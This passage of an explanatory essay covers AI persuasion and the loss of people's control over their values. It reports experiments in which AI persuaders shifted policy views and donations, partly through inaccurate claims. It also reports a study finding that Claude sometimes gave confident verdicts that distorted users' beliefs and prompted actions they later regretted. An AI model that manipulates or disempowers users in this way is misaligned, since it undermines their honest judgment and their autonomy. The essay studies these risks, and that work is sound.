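AI systems also affected what people did. In the fourth experiment, persuaders encouraged people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

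These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

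One conversation about policy is unlikely to change what somebody wants from life, but an AI system could talk to the same person every day. If ten conversations each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up, the total would be 19 points, but the experiments didn't test whether they do. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and an AI system might compare less well with a friend or doctor whom someone already trusts.

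### What happens in ordinary conversations?

An AI system can weaken people's control over their own values without trying to persuade them of anything. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

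We could use this definition to detect Nora's loss only if we knew what she really valued, which a transcript rarely shows. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

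About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgments was rarer, as was severe potential to distort actions, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

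In the moderate and severe cases involving value judgments, nearly all users had asked for a verdict on whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude often answered with great confidence. So people may give up control over their values even if nobody is trying to take it.

Sharma and colleagues also found some signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying the words weren't really theirs. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but they could have detected one only if the user had noticed it and said so in the same conversation.

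Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential positively more often than average, so a measure based on satisfaction would count many of them as successes. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the increase came from changes in the models, in the users, or in which conversations people chose to rate.

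### Persuasion or manipulation?

A ban on changing people's values would rule out much of education and politics, so protections must distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley uses "persuasion" to mean offering reasons in order to change someone's mind about a moral matter. Galley considers this an essential way of recognising others as rational agents, and argues that we have some obligation not to give up on persuading people merely because we distrust them.

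Manipulation often involves hiding one's purpose or controlling which reasons the other person hears. It doesn't require lying. An estate agent who praises a house's garden and never mentions that the cellar floods may say nothing false, but the buyer can't make a sensible decision.

The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are hard to classify. They offered reasons, but few people could check 37 claims during a short conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If an argument persuades people just as well when its premises are false, their agreement is poor evidence that they have judged it for themselves.

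We could also ask whether someone would still approve of a change in her values if she knew how it had come about. Nora might not mind that an AI system had talked her into running a bakery, but she might feel differently if she learned that a flour company had paid for the conversation. We can't just wait for her to complain, because most users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them. But if we ask what she would think with full information, someone has to decide what that information includes. Lukes's critics raised much the same problem about the idea of real interests.

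### Separating deliberation from competition

Some protections would leave people free to talk to AI systems. Governments could limit how quickly and how much such systems write. Limits like these removed the systems' lead over the coached debaters, though a slow system could still talk to millions of people at once. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which it didn't make them less persuasive. A personal AI system could check claims for its user, but it would then have considerable control over what she believed.

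Ordinary training may not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and found that choosing the answers the model scored highest didn't make disempowerment much more or less common. Developers would probably have to discourage disempowering answers deliberately.

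Christiano's more ambitious proposal is to separate deliberation from competition. People would let aligned AI systems earn money, fight wars and gather flexible influence on their behalf. Meanwhile, people would learn, talk and work out what they wanted at their own pace, and only then tell the systems how to use that influence. If the systems kept people safe, the conclusions people reached wouldn't depend much on how the competition was going. Pausing the competition would also give people time to think, but everyone would have to agree to stop.

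Persuasion is difficult to fit into this plan because it is part of both deliberation and competition. People need to hear one another's arguments to learn and settle disagreements, but the same conversations let them mislead each other. These conversations also give each side a reason to become smarter faster than the other, perhaps by relying on AI systems it doesn't fully trust. Christiano doesn't think alignment solves this problem, and he isn't sure there is a clean solution.

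Two groups could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. But they couldn't learn much from each other while apart, and either might have become hostile by the time they met again. Isolation would also remove a check on bad thinking, because a community that reasons badly usually loses influence to others that reason better. If AI systems protected such a community's wealth, it could reach absurd conclusions and still have the resources to act on them. Christiano finds this scary but on balance favours the plan.

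The competition could also spoil the deliberation by revealing a winner too soon. While neither group knows which will end up with more influence, both have a reason to promise to respect each other. That reason disappears once one of them is clearly ahead. Christiano suggests that groups in a hurry could start with a very small agreement not to find out who is winning until they have negotiated a better one.
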